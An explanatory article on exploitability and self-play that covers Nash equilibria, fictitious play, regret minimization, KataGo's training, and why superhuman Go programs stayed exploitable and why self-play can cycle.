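# Unexploitable play as the goal of self-play, and what superhuman game programs learned instead

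## What is self-play, and when is a player unexploitable?

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against current or past versions of itself. The program starts with more or less random moves, plays many games, adjusts its play based on the results, and repeats the process. It can learn this way without any human games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached world-championship level with self-play in 1992, as Plaat recounts in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that relied partly on self-play, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's successors used no human games and became even stronger.

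Game theorists call a player unexploitable if no opponent, however odd its play, can hold it below the result that perfect play would secure. This test is stricter than judging a program by whom it beats, as people usually do. Go programs far stronger than any human have failed it, losing almost every game to opponents that amateurs beat.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero. Chess, Go and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum games. A *strategy* specifies a move, or a probability for each possible move, in every situation the player might face. A trained program with its settings frozen is therefore a strategy.

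A *best response* to a strategy is a strategy that scores highest against it. Here v(σ, τ) is the average payoff to a player who uses σ against an opponent who uses τ, and b(σ) is a best response to σ. In a zero-sum game, b(σ) also minimizes σ's payoff, so v(σ, b(σ)) is the worst that σ can do. A cautious player would pick the strategy with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee this way equals the lowest payoff the second player can hold them to. This number is the *game value*, v*.

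A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one per player, from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives a short argument that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is the same as a strategy with the best worst case. In an equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, each player already receives their strategy's worst-case payoff. If another strategy had a better worst case, the player would gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. A player who has an equilibrium strategy for both seats (White and Black in chess, say) and plays each seat equally often therefore cannot lose on average to anybody. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

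Most strategies fall short of the game value against somebody. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall as

δ(σ) = v* − v(σ, b(σ))

This is the *exploitability* of σ, the amount a best response gains beyond the game value. An unexploitable strategy has δ = 0. Timbers and colleagues average this amount over the two seats. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) instead averages what each player could gain by deviating from the current pair of strategies. The two averages agree in two-player zero-sum games because the players' actual payoffs sum to zero.

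### An example: rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, with one point at stake each round. The game value is 0 because the rules are the same for both players. To find a best response, we only need to check the three strategies that make the same throw every round, because a mixture of them can't score higher on average than the best one in it.

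| Opponent always throws | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 20% (against scissors) | 30% (against paper) | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% (against rock) | 20% (against scissors) | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.2 |

The best response is to always throw paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.3 points a round. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1. The uniform mixture, which throws rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each, wins and loses equally often against any player who always makes the same throw, so no strategy beats it on average and its exploitability is 0.

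The uniform player also breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always throws rock and would lose every round to a player who always throws paper. An unexploitable strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff, but it may not take advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes.

### Hidden information and random play

In a game of *perfect information*, such as chess or Go, both players know everything relevant about the position. In a game of *imperfect information*, something is hidden, such as some of the cards in poker or the other player's simultaneous throw in rock-paper-scissors.

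Fan and Farina use matching pennies as their example, and it shows the difference that hidden information makes. Each of two players shows a coin; the first wins if the faces match and the second wins if they differ. If the second player can see the first coin, they can win by showing the other face and have no need to randomise. If the first coin is hidden, the opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so the equilibrium is for both players to pick heads or tails with equal probability. Randomising also matters in much larger games. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the opponent's position. They note that a strong player of this game must randomise at least somewhat, or an adversary who has learned the strategy can easily exploit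 it. Their program randomises among three moves at most, and often plays its first choice outright.

In a game with perfect information, a player can be unexploitable while always making the same move in a given position. Such moves can be found by working backwards from the end of the game. The rules settle the result of every finished game. One move before the end, the player to move picks the best available result, which settles the value of that position too, and so on back to the opening. Secrecy doesn't help at any point, since the opponent sees the whole position anyway. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) proves that fixed moves are enough in all two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, and concludes that randomising is useless in chess. In principle, then, an unexploitable program that never randomises also exists for Go, and publishing it in full would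 not make it any easier to beat.

### The rules of Go, as far as they matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group (diagonal contact does not count), and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes the whole group from the board.

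An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can only place one stone at a time. A group that can neither make two eyes nor save itself some other way is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. An apparent eye is false when the opponent can capture part of the wall around it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. He adds that the rule is useful but sometimes wrong.

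A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in Tromp's *The game of Go*, a common choice for computer play, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their own colour. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Computer scoring is automatic, so uncaptured dead stones can still count for their owner and prevent the opponent from scoring the empty points around them. KataGo's version of these rules removes such stones only where the surrounding stones could not be captured even if their owner passed for the rest of the game.

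White receives extra points, the *komi*, for moving second. A komi of 6.5 rules out draws because of the half point. If every point on the board belongs to one of the players, Black wins with 184 points, since White has 177 + 6.5 = 183.5, and loses with 183.

### What an unexploitable Go player would do

Without draws, the game value of Go at a given komi must be a win for one colour. An unexploitable player wins every game with that colour, against any opponent. With the other colour, the game value is a loss, so every strategy achieves at least that, even resigning on the first move. An unexploitable player may therefore lose games with the unfavoured colour, and such a defeat doesn't show that it is exploitable. But if an opponent beats a program with both colours, the program must be exploitable, whichever colour perfect play favours.

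The guarantee covers games played from the start, so the player has to play correctly only in positions that can arise given its own moves. It can play badly in all others. It can also give up points, as long as it still wins.

Nobody has proved which colour wins Go on the full board. By Plaat's figures, Go has about 250 possible moves in a typical position and around 10^170 positions, so the backward calculation is far out of reach. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) covers 5×5, 5×6 and 3×10 boards. (Positional superko is the rule against repeating an earlier position.) On 5×5, Black opens in the centre and wins even at a komi of 24.5, which requires taking all 25 points. Checking each White reply other than a pass took 1.3 to 2.3 billion search steps. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says a rigorous proof even for 7×7 is probably beyond present computers.

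### How KataGo learns

Self-play programs replace the impossible calculation with a learned guess. The standard recipe is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). KataGo follows this recipe with many refinements, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes in detail.

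The central component is a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move. It also produces a *value estimate*, its prediction of the chance of winning from that position.

On top of the network runs a search that looks ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and the number of positions it examines before a move is the number of *visits*. To decide where to look next, the search walks down the tree and at each point takes the move c with the highest score on this formula:

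V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the sum of those counts over all the moves available there. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high P(c) that the search has rarely tried, so it shrinks as N(c) grows. A move with a tiny probability and a poor first evaluation gets hardly any visits, even if it is the winning move. KataGo therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree during training, giving the noise a quarter of the weight.

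The search usually picks better moves than the raw network would. The program plays both sides of a game this way to the end, and then trains the network on two targets: the search's distribution of visits over moves, and the game's result. In AlphaZero's version the training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result, v the value estimate, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces stronger games to learn from. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, which tells it more about where a game went wrong than a bare win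 or loss does.

Wu's main run for that paper took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. To save time, the program searched fully on only a quarter of its turns (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest. A new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it. KataGo has grown a great deal since then. Its public training site lists a release of 29 July 2026 as the first to support transformers, the type of network behind language models. KataGo's transformers are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks.

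KataGo is named after *kata*, the sequence of movements that a karate student practises alone. The program also practises alone, playing every training game against itself, and new versions are tested against KataGo too. The training loop measures how well the network predicts its own search and the results of games between copies of itself. It never measures exploitability, because no step computes a best response to the current network.

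### Average strength and the worst case

The usual measure of the finished program is its Elo rating, a number fitted to match results so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven. Silver and colleagues reported AlphaZero's progress in Elo and also reported 100-game matches, in which it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and 40 to an earlier DeepMind Go program.

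KataGo is far stronger than human players by such measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that a 2022 version, with 512 visits per move, would rate about 4,500 on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. The estimate links KataGo to humans through a chain of other programs, one of which, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They caution that this record statistically supports a win rate of at least 83% against such players. The estimate also depends on strength being transitive, meaning that whoever beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one.

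A rating of this kind averages results over the opponents that happened to take part, while exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent, who may not have been among them. Timbers and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They trained an agent with a standard learning method and matched it against a program built by an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The agent lost by 0.72 points a game. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 points a game, slightly more than a best response could win against a player who acts at random.

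Nobody can compute a best response exactly for Go, and knowing a program's exact exploitability would reveal little anyway. Timbers and colleagues point out that in chess, a strong program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats either of them every time. Researchers can instead freeze the program and train an opponent against it, since finding a best response to a fixed player is an ordinary single-player learning problem. An opponent that wins gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but a failed attempt proves little because a better opponent may exist. Timbers and colleagues also propose judging a program by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

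## Is self-play meant to produce an unexploitable player?

It depends on who designed the program. Researchers who work on poker and other games with hidden information usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, and some of their methods provably reach one under ideal conditions. AlphaZero's and KataGo's designers aimed for playing strength. An idealised form of self-play would provably produce an unexploitable player in Go too, but no full-board program comes close to meeting the conditions.

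### What the designers set out to do

A reward for winning doesn't by itself define a goal for self-play. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the best behaviour for a single learner is usually whatever earns the most reward, while for several learners it may be a Nash equilibrium. With several learners, a strategy's average result depends on the opponents it meets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that nobody can maximise that average without first choosing an opponent or a mix of opponents, and a right mix may not exist. Minimising exploitability avoids this choice because it considers only the opponent that does best against the strategy.

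Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, took this second route. They turned a game-theoretic procedure from 1951 into a learning method and reported that it converged to approximate Nash equilibria in small poker games. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, presented a version with neural networks as the first scalable way to learn approximate equilibria without prior knowledge of the game. They described an equilibrium as a "fixed point of rational self-play learning", meaning that once both players have reached it, they have nothing left to learn.

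Poker programs that use counterfactual regret minimization, explained below, have the same target. So does DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces.

David Silver, who co-wrote both papers on fictitious self-play, was also the first author of the AlphaZero paper, which has a different aim. Its title refers to mastering chess and shogi with a general algorithm, and Silver and colleagues support this with Elo ratings, match results and sample games against Stockfish. Plaat likewise describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. DeepMind had presented its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, in a similar way, reporting that it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Wu's paper on KataGo is about reaching this level of play with far less computation.

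These claims are about strength against particular opponents, not against the worst possible one. The two groups also test their programs in much the same way. Fan and Farina call equilibrium-style robustness a common goal in games with hidden information, but add that equilibria are generally intractable in large games and best responses are hard to evaluate. Researchers therefore often test a program against a fixed opponent that it did not meet in training instead.

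### Fictitious play

The 1951 procedure is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) remark in *Multiagent Systems* that it isn't particularly good at this, but that its simple rule made it a popular model of learning. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each keeps a tally of the opponent's past choices, assumes the opponent will choose at random in those proportions, and plays a best response.

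The rule is easy to work through by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program plays a copy of itself and both start with rock. The copies always make the same throw, so one tally is enough for both. If two throws are equally good, the program picks the one it did not just make.

| Round | Throw | Tally (rock, paper, scissors) | Total that each throw would have earned against the tally (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
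| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, +1, +1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, +1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, +1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | +1, −2, +1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | +1, −1, 0 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | +1, 0, −1 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | +1, +1, −2 | 1/9 |

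The highest total in each row determines the next throw. With this tie-breaking rule, the highest total stays at +1, so after t rounds a best response to the average strategy wins only 1/t points a round. The average approaches the uniform mixture, which is the equilibrium, but the latest strategy keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors in runs of three. It is always a single predictable throw, so its exploitability is 1.

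Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in this way in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Her proof tracks the gap between two totals. One is the most the first player could have earned by sticking to one choice against everything the second player has done so far. The other is the least the first player could have earned if the second player had stuck to one choice. Daskalakis (2011), in *6.853 Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, shows that when both totals are divided by the number of rounds, the first is never below the game value and the second is never above it. The gap per round is therefore the sum of the two averages' exploitabilities, and Robinson had to show that it shrinks to zero.

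She used induction on the number of choices. If each player has only one choice, the gap is zero. For a larger game, cut the play into windows of T rounds and consider two kinds of window:

- Some choice is never a best response during the window. Nobody makes that choice, so play proceeds as it would in a smaller game without it. By the induction assumption, the gap then grows by at most εT, where ε is as small as we like if T is long enough.
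- Every choice is a best response at some point in the window. No choice can then have fallen far behind, because no total changes by more than the largest payoff, a, in a single round. At the end of such a window the gap is at most 4aT, however long the players have been playing.

Counting from the last window of the second kind, the gap after t rounds is at most about 4aT + εt. Dividing this bound by t gives 4aT/t + ε, which approaches ε as t grows.

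The proof gives a very slow rate. According to Daskalakis, the number of rounds needed to bring the gap per round below ε grows like a/ε raised to a power proportional to the number of strategies. In a game with many moves, a strategy fixes a move for every situation, so the number of strategies is itself exponential in the size of the game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap per round falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, but later work found a counterexample in which ties between equally good strategies are always broken unfavorably. The theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a variant of rock-paper-scissors, due to Lloyd Shapley, that is not zero-sum because a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. From some starting points in this game, even the averages never converge.

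### Playing the average

A program that relies on Robinson's theorem has to play the average of its past strategies. Rudolph and colleagues describe the simplest way: pick one past version at random before each game and play as that version to the end. This means storing every version. Heinrich and colleagues show how to merge two versions into one strategy instead. In a situation s, the merged strategy picks move m with a probability proportional to

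λ₁ · x₁(s) · π₁(s, m) + λ₂ · x₂(s) · π₂(s, m)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the versions' shares in the average, π₁ and π₂ are their move probabilities, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) measure how far each version's own choices make s likely to arise. A poker version that always folds at once has x(s) = 0 for every later situation, so it has no influence on how the merged strategy plays there.

The neural version uses two networks. The first learns an approximate best response to the opponents' behaviour. The second learns to imitate all the best responses the first has played, so it represents their average. In their Leduc poker experiments, Heinrich and Silver had the program play the best response 10% of the time and the average otherwise, which kept supplying the second network with new examples. The second network's memory held two million entries, chosen so that old moves were as likely to be kept as new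 ones. This program approached an equilibrium. When Heinrich and Silver replaced that memory with a sliding window of recent moves, training diverged.

Heinrich and Silver also trained DQN, a standard method that learns only a best response, and had a second network record its average strategy without influencing its play. DQN's latest strategy was highly exploitable, as they expected from a method that can't randomise. Its average strategy didn't approach an equilibrium either. They attributed this to the training games, which covered a narrow range of situations because DQN generated them from its current strategy alone. Averaging the strategies afterwards therefore works only if the opponents in training also play something close to the average.

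AlphaZero and KataGo don't average their strategies. Their newest accepted network plays the training games, and the last one is the finished program.

### Regret minimization

A second family of methods also gives a guarantee for the average, with a shorter argument. A player's *regret* for a choice is how much more the player would have earned by always making that choice. A method has no regret in the long run if its largest regret per round goes to zero against any opponent.

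Suppose that after many rounds both players have a regret of at most ε per round, and the first player has earned an average of u per round. Then no single choice would have earned the first player more than u + ε per round against the second player's average strategy. For the same reason, no single choice by the second player would have held the first player's average strategy to less than u − ε per round. The exploitabilities of the two average strategies therefore add up to at most 2ε.

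Fictitious play doesn't have this property against every opponent. Daskalakis points out that it amounts to "follow the leader", always choosing what has done best so far, so an opponent who predicts its choices can make it lose round after round. A no-regret method spreads its risk across the choices. Hedging, for example, gives every choice a weight, multiplies that weight by a number below 1 whenever the choice does badly, and picks at random in proportion to the weights.

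*Counterfactual regret minimization*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies the idea to games with many moves. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each situation a player can face, defined by what that player knows. It weights each learner's feedback by how likely the opponent's moves and the deal of the cards were to lead to that situation. With these weights, small regrets in all the situations add up to a small regret for the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues report that the method generally converges faster than fictitious play. It was also the first method to essentially solve a form of poker that people actually play. But the original version works through the whole game tree, and versions that sample games instead get very noisy feedback, which neural networks learn from poorly.

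### Why perfect information should make things easier

Averaging matters in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium strategy is to throw at random, while every best response is a fixed throw. A theorem that Shoham and Leyton-Brown trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1913 implies that Go has an equilibrium with fixed moves, so in principle the latest strategy can itself be an equilibrium. In an appendix, Heinrich and Silver consider fictitious play without averaging, where each new strategy is a best response to only the previous one. They state that this converges to a Nash equilibrium in finite zero-sum games with perfect information, but their poker experiments suggest that it generally does not when information is hidden.

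The reason is that each generation extends the backward calculation from the end of the game by one step. Suppose each new version finds the best move in every position, assuming the previous version plays all the later moves. The first new version plays perfectly in positions one move from the end, because no reply follows. The second plays perfectly two moves from the end, because the replies it assumes are now perfect. If the longest possible game has D moves, the program plays perfectly in every position after D generations.

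The phrase "in every position" matters because a best response to a particular opponent only has to be right in the positions that arise against that opponent. Suppose the first player in a game goes left or right, and the second player can win after either move with the correct reply. The second player currently plays the correct reply on the left but not on the right, so the first player learns to go right. The second player then learns the reply on the right, but left no longer comes up, so nothing in training preserves the reply there. If the second player forgets it, the first player goes left again, and the cycle can repeat forever. If the second player had worked out both replies at each step, it would have been unexploitable after one step.

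A player with perfect information therefore doesn't need to randomise, but still has to cover the whole game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, which they put at around 10^150 nodes for chess.

### What large programs leave out

The proofs above rest on conditions that a program for full-size Go cannot meet.

The convergence proofs assume exact best responses. An AlphaZero-style program trains its network towards the result of a limited search, which should improve on the network's current play but may be far from the best possible reply. Heinrich and colleagues use a version of fictitious play, due to Leslie and Collins, that converges with approximate best responses as long as the errors eventually vanish. They also show that the error grows only slightly at each step. If a response is within ε of the best, payoffs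 span a range R, and the average strategy moves by a fraction α towards the new response, then the old response is still within ε + α(R − ε) of the best. With payoffs from −1 to +1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.001, that bound is 0.1019, so a little extra training at each step could be enough to control the error. Nobody can check this in Go, because measuring the error requires the exact best response.

Most of the proofs also assume averaging. Heinrich and Silver tested a program that averaged badly in a small poker game, always giving recent versions a fixed share of the weight. Its exploitability fell at first and then stopped falling. In a game with perfect information, a program that covers every position doesn't need averaging. But a program that covers only some positions loses something by dropping its old versions, because they might have kept testing replies that the newest version is unlikely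 to test.

Coverage is the condition that Go programs fall furthest short of meeting. Even millions of training games can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. These are also a biased sample, made up of positions that two copies of the same program tend to play into and any others that the added noise produces.

Finally, the proofs treat a strategy as a table with a separate entry for each situation, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all positions. This lets it play well in positions it has never seen, but there may be no setting of the parameters that is right for every position, and training that corrects the network in one kind of position can spoil its play in another.

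### Making the latest strategy converge

Since about 2021, researchers have worked on methods whose latest strategy converges without averaging. These build on *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's parameters to make moves with better results more probable. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, plain policy gradient updates tend to make the two players' strategies circle the equilibrium or move away from it. Adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy pulls them inwards.

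*Magnetic mirror descent*, a method from 2023, shows how this works. At each step the new strategy π maximises

E[q] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

E[q] is the expected value of the moves that π picks. KL measures how far apart two strategies are, ρ is the reference strategy, and π_t is the current one. The second term pulls π towards the reference, and the third keeps each step small. With suitable settings, the latest strategy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, but that strategy can still be exploitable in the original game.

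The remedy is to work in rounds, using each round's solution as the reference for the next. Suppose one move earns a point and the other earns nothing, whatever the opponent does. With α = 1 and a reference that picks each move half the time, the penalised solution picks the good move 73% of the time and earns an average of 0.27 points a game less than always picking it. Using that solution as the next reference raises the share of good moves to 88%, and another round raises it to 95%.

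DeepNash's algorithm, R-NaD, works in such rounds and builds the penalty into the rewards of the game. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, put the penalty directly into the quantity that the strategy maximises. They prove that an exact version of their method, which has to evaluate every decision point in the game, gets strictly closer to an equilibrium in every round and converges to one. The practical version, NashPG, learns from sampled games with standard policy gradient updates, and they list no guarantee for it. R-NaD has a guarantee only if the program solves each round exactly, and Yu and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't carry over directly to its neural-network implementation.

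Fan and Farina cite a stronger result by Liu and colleagues, who show that in two-player zero-sum games, policy gradient with this sort of penalty reaches an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That guarantee is meaningful for small games, but for a game with as many positions as Go, polynomial time is still impossibly long.

Fan and Farina's own theorem concerns noise in training. A program judges a move by comparing how the game went afterwards with what it expected. When a single learner trains alone, most of the randomness in its later moves is exploration and fades. If the equilibrium is random, the randomness never fades, and it keeps adding noise to the program's estimates of earlier moves even when the program knows the exact value of every position. Fan and Farina average over the later moves the program might have made instead of using only the ones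 it did make. They prove that the resulting estimates point the updates in the right direction on average and are less noisy, provided the program's move values are accurate enough. This helps training, but it doesn't bound how exploitable the resulting strategy is.

Simple methods may also work better than their reputation suggests. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO, a standard policy gradient method, has rough counterparts of all three terms in the formula above: it maximises reward, can favour randomness, and limits the size of each update. They compared PPO and two similar methods with four specialised ones, including R-NaD and the neural version of fictitious play, in five games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did not outperform the simple ones. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers tuned PPO poorly, partly because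 they expected it to fail and partly because these games need a stronger push towards randomness than single-player problems do.

### Was the weakness of the Go programs predictable?

If the designers never promised an unexploitable Go program, the expectation came from people who inferred it from the training method. Wang and colleagues describe the reasoning, which their results contradicted. In self-play, a program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, which resembles adversarial training, a somewhat effective defence for image classifiers. Idealised self-play also provably converges to an equilibrium. One might therefore hope that a program would become more robust as it became stronger. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weaknesses, because optimal play is intractable in Go, but thought these could be very hard to find, since self-play tends to discover easy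 exploits and train them away.

When the attack on KataGo came out, a critic on Twitter called the failure of naive self-play to produce unexploitable strategies "textbook level material", citing Shoham and Leyton-Brown. The attack's developers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

The critic was right about self-play in general. In all the textbook's examples of fictitious play, the current strategies keep changing and, at best, their averages settle. But in those games both players choose at the same time. For games like Go, the book gives the backward calculation, which does find an equilibrium. A reader could predict that no program would carry it out for a game as large as Go. The book doesn't indicate how large the remaining errors would be, or that a player weaker than most amateurs could exploit them.

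The hopeful view relied on a guarantee that, in two-player constant-sum games, holds only when self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, as MacQueen and Wright state in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. They also warn that the opponents a program meets after training may behave very differently from the copies it trained against. A program that stops short of equilibrium has learned to deal with its copies, and no theorem covers how it will do against other opponents.

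## Why can self-play go round in circles?

Each step of self-play aims to produce a new version that beats the current one. This leads to a strong player only if the new version also beats the older versions, which it may never have played. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on this assumption. The assumption fails when results are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program can then beat its predecessor at every step and end up back where it started.

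### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues write φ(v, w) for the result of player v against player w. It is positive if v wins more often than it loses, and φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They assume a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Go is symmetric if each pair plays one game with each colour.

Their theorem splits every such game into two parts that add up to φ. In the *transitive part*, each player has a rating f, and the result is the difference between the ratings:

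φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In the *cyclic part*, every player's average result against all players is zero, so wins against some opponents always come with losses to others.

To split the results into a rating part and a cyclic part, let player v's rating, f(v), be its average result against all players. Subtracting the rating differences from the actual results leaves the cyclic part. Suppose there are only three players, and A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A and C tie. If each player's average includes a tie against itself, the ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

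| Match | Actual result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B against C | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Going by the ratings, A should beat C by 2 points. The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors worth 2 points a match, and C's win in it cancels A's advantage.

Larger groups of players leave far more room for cycles. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the ratings of m players contribute m − 1 independent numbers, while the cyclic part contributes (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. For 100 players, that is 99 for the ratings and 4,851 for the cyclic part.

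Elo ratings leave out the cyclic part. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proves that if φ is the logarithm of the odds of winning, Elo ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if the cyclic part is zero. The cyclic part can be nonzero even when no players beat each other in a cycle. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe three players. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second almost always beats the third. The first player is clearly the best, but Elo can rate the second higher because it beats the third so often.

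The split also depends on who counts as "everybody", so adding a program trained to beat one particular player can change it.

### A run of self-play that never gets stronger

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the cyclic part with the *disc game*. Each player picks a point in a disc, which we can give a radius of 1, and the result is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If each player is a point in a plane, v's score against w is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. A player therefore beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, and their results are more decisive the further out they are. The player at the centre ties with everybody.

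The best response to any point other than the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it. Suppose self-play starts at (1, 0) and finds an exact best response at every step.

| Version | Position | Result against previous version | Result against version 1 | Average result against the whole disc | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
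| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each version beats the one before it by the largest possible margin. But version 4 loses to version 1, and version 5 is identical to version 1. Neither the average result nor the exploitability ever improves. Developers who only looked at matches between consecutive versions would think the program was steadily getting better.

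Taking small steps doesn't help. If a program at the point w steps in the direction that most improves its result against its current self, it moves at right angles to the line from the centre to w. It then beats its old self but ends up slightly further from the centre. With steps a tenth as long as its current distance from the centre, it goes around once in about 63 steps and doubles its distance in about 140. A program that starts near the unexploitable centre therefore becomes more and more exploitable until it reaches the rim.

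### Stronger against whom?

Balduzzi and colleagues write that in an intransitive game "there is no longer a clear objective", because we want players to get stronger but it is unclear against whom.

In a transitive game this question doesn't matter. The player with the highest f does best against every opponent w, so a program could in theory train against a single opponent forever. In practice, a program that wins nearly every game against its opponent gets almost no signal about how to improve. Self-play avoids this by providing an opponent of equal strength, and Balduzzi and colleagues consider it well suited to games that the Elo model describes. The player with the highest rating has the best average result and never loses on average to anyone, so it is also unexploitable.

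In the disc game, a program should move clockwise to beat its current version. To minimise its exploitability, it should instead move to the centre, which gains it nothing against its current version. It cannot raise its average result, which is zero at every point on the disc.

This objection applies to the goal of getting stronger, but not to the goal of finding an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues give a good reason to want more than an equilibrium. If we change a game's rules so that either player can always force a tie, an equilibrium strategy becomes trivial to find, but a program that uses it has learned nothing about the rest of the game. They therefore propose improving a population of players instead of looking for a single best one.

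### Learning rules that orbit the equilibrium

The disc game is artificial, but common learning rules circle in much the same way in ordinary games. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every choice would have earned, then picks the mixture of choices that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which is usually smaller for more even mixtures. The family includes the hedging rule from the previous section and a form of gradient descent.

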